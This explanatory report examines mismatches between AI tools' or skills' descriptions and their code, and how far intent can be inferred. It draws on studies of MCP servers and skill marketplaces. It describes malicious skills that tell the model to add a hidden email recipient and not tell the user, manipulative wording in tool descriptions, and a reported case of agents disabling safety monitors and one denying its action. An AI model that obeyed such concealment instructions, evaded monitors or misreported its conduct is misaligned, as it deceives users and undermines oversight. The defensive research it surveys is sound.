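# Whether intent should matter when an AI component's behavior diverges from its description

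## What does it mean for an AI component to behave differently from its description?

AI systems built on large language models do much of their work through components that other people wrote, such as tools that search files or send mail, packaged skills, online services, and sometimes a second model rented by the call. The system, or whoever assembles it, picks a component by reading a description of what it does, but sometimes the component does something else. The causes range from a forgotten edit to fraud. How much the cause should matter is an open question, and the answer affects which safeguards users put in place, who pays for any resulting harm, and what happens after an incident.

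MCP-PDF2MD, a small public tool, is a good test case. It turns PDF files into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. Glama's *convert_pdf_file*, a page in an online directory of such tools, reproduces the text that an AI model receives about the tool's main function: "Convert local PDF file to Markdown, supports single file or file list." A few more lines explain the inputs, a file path and a switch for optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from scanned pages. The code, shown on the same page, checks that the file exists and that its name ends in ".pdf", requests an upload link from a remote service named MinerU, and sends the whole file to that link. It then polls MinerU every few seconds until the job is done, downloads the result and unpacks it. All of the conversion happens remotely, so a user who converts a draft contract also sends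 a copy of it to someone else's server.

The same tool, or a closely related one, probably appears in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which programs called servers offer tools to language models. Shi, Zhang and colleagues do not name the tool, but the function name and the upload step match, and the description is nearly identical: "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." They classify it as a privacy harm.

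The installation page for *MCP-PDF2MD* names the MinerU service in its first sentence and explains how to apply for the access key the tool needs to run, so anyone who followed those steps knows that an outside service does the conversion. The model that later picks the tool has only the short description, and a colleague who uses the assistant without having set it up may have even less information.

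### Why a description matters more when a model reads it

The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the user's request and the context. A tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. It may also contain an output schema and annotations about the tool's behavior. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but a person approving a call to convert_pdf_file would typically see the tool's name and a file path, neither of which reveals the upload.

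Other components have other kinds of description. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, studied skills, which are folders that package a capability for a model. A file usually named SKILL.md holds the description, and separate scripts do the work. When the component is itself a model, the description may be little more than a product name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a situation in which a provider advertises a particular model, say Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the customer receives only text. The provider may be running a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from a different family. Model cards and sales claims also count as descriptions here, because other people rely on them.

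Software has always had bad documentation, but Shi and colleagues argue that it matters more for MCP tools than for phone apps. People read an app's description and can make up for a poor one by drawing on experience, being suspicious or refusing permissions. A model choosing among MCP tools uses their descriptions as a direct input to its plan, and it cannot inspect the code while it plans. MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool's description matches its code.

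A description's wording also affects how often a component is selected. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compared pairs of identical tools after editing the description of only one. Adding a sentence that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to use it whenever possible raised its use more than sevenfold with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Combinations of edits raised it more than elevenfold. Since the tools were identical, the added claim was false. Both models are now old and newer ones may be less affected, but a later study, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), still found large effects. Servers whose descriptions met a quality standard were up to 260% more likely to be selected over equivalent competitors. Accuracy was one of the standard's four dimensions, so wording that gets a component selected can also be honest.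 It doesn't have to be, though, and an author who wants a component to be used has a reason to overstate what it does.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an annotation is a short machine-readable flag, such as `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool that changes nothing in its environment. A March blog post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls every such flag a hint. A server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the original design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it knows it cannot trust. The designers compromised by requiring clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. For anything that needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running code in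 an environment that limits what it can reach.

### When a difference counts as a mismatch

No description covers everything a program does, and nobody would want to read one that did. Some test has to separate ordinary brevity from a real discrepancy. Shi and colleagues offer one that is precise enough to argue with. They treat a tool as a pair, $T = (D, C)$, where $D$ is everything about the tool that the model can read (name, input schema and description) and $C$ is the code. $\Phi$ stands for what the tool is for and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed and an actual version. Description and code are inconsistent when

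$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

A tool behaves differently from its description if its real function differs from the claimed one, or if running it has at least one effect that the description does not disclose. Functions have to match exactly, so promising too much counts as a mismatch, as does disclosing too little. Effects only have to stay within the disclosed set, so a description that warns of a deletion that never happens passes. MCP's annotation defaults also favor overwarning, since they treat a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive.

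Shi and colleagues use one imaginary file-search tool to illustrate seven subtypes of mismatch. The first four rows below concern the tool's function, and the last three concern its effects.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files, then cloud storage too, and merges the results |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
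| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the local file of that name |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the entire disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, then searches |
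| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the user's query to a remote server |

The notation makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. "Process local files" doesn't specify a definite function, so the inequality has nothing to compare. Someone has to choose the threshold at which resource use counts as overconsumption. A tool that searches cloud storage without disclosing it presumably also sends the query off the machine, so it may count as data leakage too. Shi and colleagues allow for such overlaps and count each case under its main subtype.

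They put their PDF example under both overclaimed functionality and data leakage. In Glama's wording, "Convert local PDF file", the word "local" might describe the conversion or only the file. The input description, which asks for a "PDF file local path", favors the second reading. On that reading, the functional claim is true and the first half of the test reveals no mismatch. The second half still reveals one, because the file's contents go to an outside company and the text that the model receives does not disclose this.

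He and colleagues, by contrast, count only security-relevant behavior that goes beyond the declared scope, such as reading a password or opening a network connection, so a skill that promises too much is outside their definition. They also exclude what they call a coarser description, where the script only adds a detail within the declared scope, such as writing a promised summary report to `output/report.json`. Their example of a true inconsistency is a skill described as reading target files and running a fixed analysis, whose script also reads an access key and sends it to a remote address. Uploading a user's document unannounced seems much closer to sending the access key than to writing the report to a particular path. But He and colleagues treat the whole SKILL.md file, including headers and free text, as the description, while Shi and colleagues count only what reaches the model. If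 the installation page of MCP-PDF2MD counted as part of its description, the upload would arguably be disclosed.

The same difficulty arises with rented models. *API-TAIL* (2026) is a method for catching providers that serve a cheaper model than the one they bill for. It is based on the observation that an honest provider may run the advertised model somewhat differently from the person checking it. An audit that compares the service with a single reference copy will flag these legitimate differences as substitution, so the method must keep its false alarm rate at or below 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation.

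A neutral word for a difference that passes whatever test applies is *mismatch*. It implies nothing about how the difference arose.

### Mistakes, bad decisions and malice

Nothing in the table of seven subtypes refers to intent. Shi and colleagues define inconsistency "regardless of the server author's intent", and He and colleagues also decline to attribute intent. The search tool that uploads queries could contain debugging code that somebody forgot to remove, a usage counter that its author thinks harmless, or code meant to spy on people, and the lines of code might be identical in all three cases.

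Some mismatches are unintentional. Typically, a programmer changes the code without updating the description. This is *drift*, or negligent drift if reasonable care would have prevented it. At the other extreme is *deception*, where someone creates or maintains a mismatch so that others will rely on a false description. Other cases fall between honest error and lying, so the roughly one in ten tools that Shi and colleagues found inconsistent need not all be one or the other.

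Reliability engineers abandoned that simple division long ago. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the field's standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. The paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether the fault arose in development or in use, and whether it lies in hardware or software. Of the 256 conceivable combinations, it lists 31 as likely.

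For faults that people cause, the classification turns on three distinctions.

- *Malicious or nonmalicious.* A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces with the objective of harming the system during its use. A Trojan horse is the standard example.
- *Deliberate or nondeliberate.* This applies only where there was no malice. A nondeliberate fault comes from a mistake, an action that the person did not intend and was not aware of. A deliberate one comes from a bad decision: the person meant to do exactly that, and it was wrong.
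- *Accident or incompetence.* This too applies only without malice, and it covers mistakes and bad decisions alike. Some people, and some whole organizations, lack the competence for the job they took on. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to settle which it was.

Deliberate but nonmalicious faults don't fit the simple contrast. The 1992 edition of the vocabulary included intentional malicious faults, and only later work added the nonmalicious kind. These faults generally come from trade-offs in which a developer accepts some drawback to get acceptable speed, ease of use, or lower cost.

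MCP-PDF2MD fits this pattern well. Somebody chose to have MinerU do the conversion, and the installation page advertises that choice as a selling point, so the upload is deliberate. Its omission from the text the model sees could easily be accidental. The author registered the function without writing a separate description, and in that case, as Shi and colleagues explain, the Python toolkit for MCP passes along the comment at the top of the function. The model therefore had to choose based only on the kind of note programmers write for each other. Nothing public confirms this guess about the author's state of mind, but the case shows that "was it intentional?" is two questions, one about the behavior and one about the description, and the answers can differ.

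The 2004 classes do not fully fit descriptions. Avižienis and colleagues add that the people behind deliberate, nonmalicious faults did not realize at the time that the result of their decision was a fault. But an author might learn from a user that the description omits the upload, agree, and put off the correction because other work is more pressing. This is a *known gap*, a mismatch that its maker knows about and leaves in place without aiming to mislead. Deception can also occur without malice. A developer who exaggerates a tool's abilities to win more calls wants readers to believe something false, yet may not want to harm anybody's system. That deception is hard to call malicious by the 2004 definition.

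The taxonomy also helps show that the description may be the defective part, which talk of lying tends to hide. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is supposed to do, and they recognize faults in the specification itself. They warn that off-the-shelf components may come with specifications that are "incomplete or even incorrect". Processor makers continue to find design faults after production has started, and they publish them as "errata" in updates to the specification. The fault stays in the chip, but the specification now describes it accurately. Adding one sentence to MCP-PDF2MD's description would likewise make it match the component's behavior.

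### The legal ladder

Lawyers sort conduct by state of mind as well, with finer steps. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, arranges the steps as a hierarchy in which blame rises with each level, and puts liability without any mental element at the bottom. The usual American definitions of the upper four come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that many US states have adapted. Applied to the author of a false description, the steps from lowest to highest are roughly these:

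- Strict liability: the description was false and harm followed, and the author's state of mind is irrelevant.
- Negligence: the author should have been aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk that the description was false.
- Recklessness: the author was aware of that risk and consciously disregarded it.
- Knowledge: the author was aware that the description was false.
- Purpose: the author's aim was that readers should believe it.

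Each step includes those below it, so proof of purpose also satisfies a rule that requires only negligence. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it is false. A maker who suspects that a description is wrong and avoids checking may therefore count as knowing that it is wrong.

These definitions come from criminal law, and the terms have different meanings in other contexts. Under the Code, negligence requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while in civil cases it is ordinarily just the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Ashton cautions that the terms also vary between countries.

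Even so, the ladder has a place for the case that the fault taxonomy leaves out. A known gap belongs at knowledge, because the maker knows the text is false without wanting anyone to believe it. Negligent drift belongs at negligence, and deception at purpose. Drift that reasonable care would not have caught belongs at the bottom, where only strict liability can apply. People disagree about how far apart knowledge and purpose are. Ashton borrows an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. In it, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, without wanting the passengers to die but knowing that they almost certainly will. English law can treat that as intent to kill. Few known gaps are comparable, but the example shows why a maker's claim that they weren't trying to mislead anyone may not settle the question of intent.

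### Whose intent?

The discussion so far has treated only the component's author as possibly responsible for the divergence. The author wrote the code and usually the description as well, and is often one person with a public repository and no customers in the ordinary sense.

A company that sells, distributes or deploys the component has its own knowledge and intentions, so far as companies have them. It may know less than the author, having copied the description without reading the code, or it may know more. A copy of the PDF tool is on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, under the name iflow-mcp-futureunreal-pdf2md, with the same installation text. The name joins the original author's account name to another label, which suggests but does not prove that somebody else repackaged the tool. If so, the distributor is passing on a description it did not write. With rented models,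 the developer may have described the model accurately, and the mismatch begins when a hosting company serves something else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* allows that the company may do so "intentionally or unintentionally". *API-TAIL* focuses on a case that is hard to explain innocently, in which a dishonest provider saves money by sending a small random share of requests to a cheaper substitute while most answers remain genuine.

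The model itself is the most disputed candidate. Ashton is concerned with systems that learn to do harmful things that neither their programmers nor their owners asked for. An owner who wanted the harm is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool to commit a crime. If the owner did not want it, responsibility may depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, and possibly nobody is criminally responsible. Models can also describe their own conduct falsely. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one OpenAI agent denied an action it had taken, and the company has not determined why it behaved as it did. Developers do use terms from the legal ladder for their models. Anthropic called its models' conduct in several security incidents "reckless" in September 2026, while conceding that its earlier claims about what a model had believed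 were too strong.

Intent can differ between the author, the company and the model within a single incident. An honest author may write a tool, a careless company may ship it with an old description, and a model may then incorrectly output that the user's document never left the machine. Calling the incident deliberate or accidental therefore requires specifying whose intent is meant.

### What depends on the answer

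For MCP-PDF2MD, the cause could affect three decisions, which different people make at different times. The first is which safeguards to use. A law firm that gives its staff an AI assistant has to decide in advance whether convert_pdf_file may contact the internet, whether a person must approve each call, and whether to test the tool before trusting it. The firm must decide without knowing why the description omits the upload, and usually without knowing about the omission at all.

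Liability comes up after a confidential document has leaked and a client wants compensation. By then there may be messages, earlier versions of the code and witnesses. A court can consider what the author knew, whether the installation page gave enough warning, and whether the distributor or the seller of the assistant should have checked.

Incident response falls in between, and responders often act within hours of the discovery, on little evidence. A directory operator can ask the author to correct one sentence of the description, or they can remove the tool, warn everyone who installed it and start reviewing everything else the author has published.

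## How often does this happen, and how much of it is deliberate?

### Comments that fall behind the code

An MCP tool's description is sometimes a code comment, as with MCP-PDF2MD. Since at least 2007, researchers have studied comments that no longer match their code. A comment has no effect on a running program, so nothing breaks when a programmer edits the code and forgets to update the comment. Programmers also have little to gain from misleading each other. Studies of comments therefore give some idea of how often code and its description diverge by accident in ordinary work.

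*Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the early work. In 2007 Tan and colleagues built iComment, a program that extracts rules from comments about locks and function calls and checks whether the code follows them. It found 60 inconsistencies in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. In 33 of them, more than half, the comment was right and the code had a bug, so updating the comment would have been the wrong repair. In the other 27 the comment was wrong, and two outdated comments in Mozilla had already caused new bugs. These counts don't give an overall rate of inconsistency, because iComment covered only a few topics.

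Fluri and colleagues, also in 2007, traced comments through successive versions of three open-source programs and found that 97% of comment changes happened in the same revision as the related code change. This figure covers only comments that somebody changed, so it leaves out those that people forgot to update.

Radmanesh and colleagues wanted to know whether stale comments lead to bugs. They took eight Apache projects written in Java and used an algorithm that starts from a bug fix and works back to the commit (a saved set of changes) that introduced the bug. They sampled those commits, added an equal number that had introduced no known bug, and compared each one with every commit from the previous seven days. For each method that had changed in between, GPT-3.5 judged whether the comment still fit the code. This produced 8,380 records with a mismatched comment, of which 5,067 led to a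 bug-introducing commit and 3,313 did not. Among records with an accurate comment, the split was 34,183 to 33,962. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{5067/3313}{34183/33962} \approx 1.52$$

Radmanesh and colleagues describe this as making a bug about 1.5 times more likely, which overstates the association. The shares are 60% and 50%, and the sample was designed so that half of its commits introduced bugs. With a 14-day window the odds ratio falls to 1.14, and three of the eight projects show the opposite association. Stale comments also may not cause the bugs, since people changing code in a hurry could easily both neglect comments and introduce bugs.

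By the same counts, roughly 11% of the records had a mismatched comment, although another set of totals in the paper implies about 6%. The records were recently changed methods in well-maintained projects, and GPT-3.5 judged them with no hand-checked answers to compare its judgments against.

In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) examined 600 cases where a widely used dataset labels a comment as inconsistent with its code, and found that 274 of the labels (46%) were wrong. The dataset's makers had assumed that when a programmer changes a comment along with the code, the old comment must have become wrong. Often the programmer had only added or removed a detail. In one case, the programmer cut the words about the primary key from "Removes the account with the primary key from the database". Counting every such edit as drift would nearly double the true figure.

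### Mismatched tools and skills

The large measurements of AI components date from 2026. Shi and colleagues examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, the language of nearly 40% of working servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. Among the remaining 17,030, the researchers found 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2% of the tools with a description and 9.93% of all the tools. In total, 775 servers (35% of those examined) had at least one mismatched tool.

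Their checker gathers a tool's code, following calls to the author's other functions up to three levels deep, and gives the code and description to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, asking once whether they are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, a third prompt decides. On 400 real tools that reviewers had labeled by hand, asking only about consistency missed more than half of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

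The combined method did much better. Reviewers cleared 8 of 200 tools it had flagged and found mismatches in 5 of 200 it had passed. Shi and colleagues calculate from these results that the method finds 97% of mismatches. But their test sample was half flagged and half passed, whereas passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one in the full collection. If 2.5% of all passed tools are mismatched, the method missed nearly 400, and the true mismatch rate is about 13% of tools with descriptions. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the published mismatch rate is probably somewhat low.

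Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of mismatches, and undisclosed side effects of all kinds made up about a quarter. 183 servers, about 8% of the total, had three or more mismatched tools each and accounted for 60% of all mismatches. A server with several mismatches usually repeated the same kind. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared habits and templates explain this. If so, the 1,907 mismatches come from far fewer decisions, whether careless or not.

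Some cases look like accidents. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates, presumably because somebody copied the wrong description. Other cases are harder to interpret. A trading tool is described as requiring the user to approve every order, but its code sends orders straight to the exchange. The author may have planned a confirmation step and never written it, or removed it during testing, or lied. Shi and colleagues use this tool as an example both of unexpected behavior and of what a malicious author could exploit.

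He et al. found a similar rate with a different method. They collected skills in March 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community marketplaces, and kept the 4,556 that contained both a SKILL.md file and code in a language they could analyze. Two reviewers checked every skill without seeing each other's verdicts or those of the team's automated checker. They confirmed undisclosed security-relevant behavior in 428 skills, or 9.4%. The checker had caught 413 of these and raised 74 false alarms. Another 24.3% of skills had descriptions that were merely less detailed than the code, and counting these would have more than tripled the rate.

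The study's main strength is that people reviewed everything, but they worked fast. Each reviewer took about nine working days, which is roughly 500 skills a day, or one a minute. Their verdicts also matched the checker's on all 1,106 of the less detailed descriptions, which is surprising because He and colleagues concede that the boundary between a less detailed description and an inconsistent one is partly subjective.

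In about half of the confirmed cases the checker caught, a skill reads a password or access key and sends it to an outside service, and its description doesn't mention this. Some of these cases may be theft, but the category also includes skills whose descriptions mention the outside service and leave out only the key. Many online services identify customers by having them send back a key the service issued, so a good part of this group could be ordinary. Another 22% of the cases pass a user's input or the contents of local files to system commands.

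The two rates are so close mostly by coincidence. Overclaiming makes up more than a third of the mismatches Shi and colleagues counted, but He and colleagues did not count it.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined a narrower kind of description, the list of tools that a skill's author allows the agent to use without asking the user each time. Of 6,061 skills with readable headers, 770 included such a list, and 457 of those lists (59%) omitted something that the skill's files could do. Because the format defines the list as advance approvals rather than an inventory, an omission isn't necessarily a false statement. The opposite error, approving tools that the skill did not appear to need, occurred in 304 cases and has a more direct effect, because each extra approval removes a confirmation prompt.

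Their data also show how a skill can drift when its author does nothing. Of the 2,871 skills that declare dependencies on other software, 2,830 leave at least one without a fixed version. Whoever maintains that software can change what the skill does, by accident or on purpose, while the description stays the same.

### Counting malice directly

Other studies focus more on malice than on descriptions. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. In 5.2%, they found patterns that, in their view, strongly suggest malicious intent. But they had assigned each pattern a severity in advance, and every skill containing the pattern received that rating. For example, they always rated collecting access keys from a computer's settings as high severity. They acknowledge that their method cannot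 reliably distinguish malicious code from code that is negligent or risky for some other reason. On 200 hand-labeled skills, 87% of the method's alarms were correct, and it found 83% of the vulnerable skills.

Pandey and colleagues scored signs that a skill's author intends harm separately from how much the skill could reach if something went wrong. Between July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from the marketplaces SkillsMP and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. A Claude model read each skill's files. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a Gemini model assessed the record of most runs. This produced a threat score between 0 and 1 for each skill, with 0.5 as the threshold for "suspicious" and 0.7 for "malicious". In all, 338 skills (5.4%) scored at least 0.5, and 206 of those scored at least 0.7.

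A separate exposure score, from 0 to 10, reflects what a skill can touch and how freely the agent can act with it. Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run system commands, and 13% that they could read credentials. At the two highest of four exposure levels, 1,306 skills were judged benign and 315 were flagged. No flagged skill had low exposure. By these measurements, most skills that could do serious damage show no sign of a hostile author.

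Offensive security tools were the largest group of threats, making up about a third of the skills with any threat signal. These tools can be used by criminals or by professionals hired to test a company's defenses. The description of such a tool may be completely accurate.

The scanner's reliability is only partly known. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 2.1% of the benign verdicts are wrong. The scanner could therefore have missed up to about 125 threats, compared with the 338 flagged skills. Pandey and colleagues give no error rate for the flagged skills because their human review was unfinished. When they scanned 89 skills again, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same.

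Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner. The paper discloses this interest and the lack of any third-party evaluation. The scan reports, prompts and scoring rules are not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Metano Labs has a profiling tool and stands to benefit if marketplaces accept the paper's conclusion that they should look beyond malice and profile what every skill can do.

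Pandey and colleagues note that their 5.4% is close to the 5.2% from *Agent Skills in the Wild* and call this weak evidence. It is very weak, because both studies drew on SkillsMP and relied heavily on language models for their verdicts, and each rate depends on the threshold chosen.

The study with the strictest standard of proof has by far the lowest rate. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate three to five times, with a 60-second limit, in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. Suspicious behavior appeared in 762 candidates. Two reviewers independently examined those and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the skills collected.

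That rate is a lower bound, because nobody ran the other 94,093 skills and the short test missed some attacks among the candidates. When the researchers went back to 413 unconfirmed candidates, they judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93% of the 413 contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Nobody knows how many of those were hostile, but if all of them were, the overall rate would be about 4%.

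The count also depends heavily on a single unidentified actor, who made 85 of the 157 skills from one template, each impersonating a different brand. The actor tells users that their credentials are "never transmitted", but the skills download and run code from a remote server. This is clearly deception, but it is one decision repeated 85 times, and without it the confirmed count would fall by more than half.

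Two of the other cases resemble mismatches that could be innocent elsewhere. One is a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that call a "backup script". The script uploads the user's file to an outside server, much as MCP-PDF2MD does to convert a document. The other, Plan Refine, redirects every request meant for a Claude model to a server the attacker controls and substitutes a different model, as a dishonest hosting company might. The attacker can also read everything the user sends.

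### Why the deliberate share is still unknown

With one set of studies counting mismatches and another counting malice, it is tempting to divide. If 0.16% of skills are malicious and 9.4% are mismatched, fewer than 2% of mismatches would be deliberate. Replacing 0.16% with the 5.4% from Pandey and colleagues raises the answer to 57%. Neither result means much. The share in question is

$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{P(\text{deliberate and mismatch})}{P(\text{mismatch})}$$

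The numerator has to count deliberate mismatches in the same population as the denominator. The available studies count different things in different places.

| Study | What it counted | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tools whose code and description differ | 19,200 tools on Python MCP servers | 9.9% |
| He and colleagues | Undisclosed security-relevant behavior | 4,556 skills that include code | 9.4% |
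| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Code or text patterns rated as likely malicious | 31,132 skills | 5.2% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Threat score of 0.5 or more | 6,309 skills of middling popularity | 5.4% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Malicious behavior that reviewers confirmed | 98,380 skills, of which 4,287 were run | At least 0.16% |

Even studies of the same marketplaces cover different populations. He and colleagues excluded every skill without code. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 88.5% of skills consisted only of instructions, so the later study's 98,380 skills probably include many that He and colleagues would have excluded.

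Malicious components don't always diverge from their descriptions, either. For 42 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, a reader could have inferred everything the skill did from its documentation. In one skill for sending email, the SKILL.md file instructs the model to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient and not to mention this to the user. He and colleagues count that whole file as the description, so they would find no mismatch, though the user would surely see one.

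The mismatch studies don't show how many mismatches are deliberate, because they don't attribute intent. He and colleagues also assume that component authors are not trying to evade their checker. A deceptive author has a strong reason to hide the relevant code, so deliberate mismatches may well be among those that such checkers miss most often.

Counts of malicious skills miss any that were deleted before the data was collected. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 7,353 of the 42,447 skills it found, or 17.3%, led to deleted repositories. It suggests that malicious skills were probably more common among these, since platforms and users remove them when they discover them. The marketplaces later removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, so a new crawl would find fewer malicious skills even if just as many people were making them.

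The hardest problem is that deception need not be malicious. A malware search will not count an author who only exaggerates a tool's abilities to get it called more often, yet Shi and colleagues found roughly 675 cases of overclaiming.

Many of those cases may have a milder explanation. Shi and colleagues suggest that authors often describe features they intend to build. But an author who advertises a feature before writing it knows that the description is false for now. This is deception if the author wants people to rely on the claim in the meantime, and a known gap if not. None of the researchers in these studies asked the authors which it was.

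## Can anyone tell whether a mismatch was deliberate?

Asking the author is of limited help, because someone who forgot to update a description and someone who lied in it would probably both say that they forgot. An investigator has to rely mostly on earlier versions of the component, the author's other work, what the author gained, and any attempt to keep users from noticing the mismatch.

### Clues in an author's work

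Most public tools and skills sit in repositories that keep each saved version with its date, so an investigator can check whether the description was ever true. If it matched the code at first and a later change to the code broke the match, the most likely cause is drift. A description that was false from the first version is more suspicious, although the author may have advertised a planned feature and never written it. A description that the author edited to remove a disclosure is more suspicious still.

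The record is often incomplete. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to collect the skills listed on three marketplaces, but 21,800 had disappeared from the linked repositories. They also found that the listings for 121 skills still pointed to seven abandoned repositories, whose names a stranger could have registered and filled with new content. If someone had taken one over, the original author would have had nothing to do with the resulting mismatch. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers.

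Repeated mismatches across an author's components suggest a shared cause, which can be a habit or a plan. Shi and colleagues attribute the repeated mismatches they found on some servers to habits and templates. The 85 brand-impersonating skills that Liu and colleagues traced to a single actor also came from a template, and share 26 identical lines. But depending on the component, 71% to 89% of the visible parts were specific to the impersonated brand, compared with 13% of the hidden instructions that steer the model. Someone who tailors the visible parts far more than the hidden ones is probably thinking about what users will believe.

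Looking at who benefits from a mismatch helps less, because honest authors benefit from their choices too. Nobody gains when a tool described as a weather service looks up exchange rates, so a copying error is the natural explanation. An author who exaggerates a tool's abilities gains calls, and one who secretly uploads data gains that data. But the study by Shi and colleagues opens with a weather tool that also saves the cities a user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service. Its developer may think of this as ordinary product improvement and never wonder whether the description should mention it.

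An instruction to hide an action from the user is much harder to explain innocently. Liu and colleagues counted 20 secrecy instructions and four orders to operate silently in their confirmed malicious skills. One skill forbids the model to use its tool for asking the user questions. An honest author might tell a model not to clutter a conversation with routine steps, but would have little reason to stop it from asking for permission.

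Secrecy instructions are a form of *concealment*, which here means observable steps that make a mismatch harder to find, whatever the state of mind behind them. Disguised code is another form, but only 15 of the 157 malicious skills used it. More often, the documentation left something out, such as an address that the skill contacts. Liu and colleagues are right that honest developers have no reason to hide functionality, but a developer may omit something without trying to hide it. For example, the text that MCP-PDF2MD gives the model also leaves out the service it contacts, but its installation page advertises that service.

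Liu and colleagues also offer a statistical argument. The malicious skills they studied contain four vulnerabilities on average, which they consider too many to be accidental. Two behaviors, collecting access keys and sending data to outside servers, occur together in 58 of the 157 skills, with an odds ratio of 2.24. They argue that each behavior can be innocent alone but that the combination signals intent. However, reviewers had already judged all 157 skills malicious, so the odds ratio only compares malicious skills with one another and doesn't show how common the combination is in honest ones. Any ordinary client for a paid online service reads a key and sends data. The result is also statistically weaker than they report. They say its p-value of 0.020 survives a correction for multiple comparisons, but correcting for the 91 pairs of patterns they mention would require a p-value below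 about 0.0005.

How convincing a clue is also depends on how common deliberate mismatches are to begin with. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid E)}{P(\text{not deliberate} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(E \mid \text{not deliberate})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{not deliberate})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a clue is ten times as common in deliberate mismatches as in others. If 2% of mismatches are deliberate, finding the clue raises the probability that a mismatch was deliberate to 17%. If 57% are deliberate, it rises to 93%. Both starting percentages come from crude division of the published counts, so the same clue could justify either a polite question or an accusation. Combining several clues doesn't solve this unless they are independent, and 85 skills made from one template should count as closer to one clue than to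 85.

### Scanners that disagree

Marketplaces can't investigate every author, so they use automated scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' own scans mark 6% of skills as suspicious on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub. Some of this spread could reflect real differences between the skills they carry. For example, ClawHub's skills include scripts about three times as often as those elsewhere.

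Much of the disagreement remains even when scanners examine the same skills. Five scanners examined 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and at least one of them flagged 8,402. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by just one scanner each, and 33 by all five. A scanner that the researchers built on GPT-5.3 flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's flagged only a tenth of those that the GPT-based scanner flagged.

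Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that the scanners raise false alarms because they look at each skill in isolation. They drew a random sample of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own had rated as serious, and had a language model compare each one with the project around it. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

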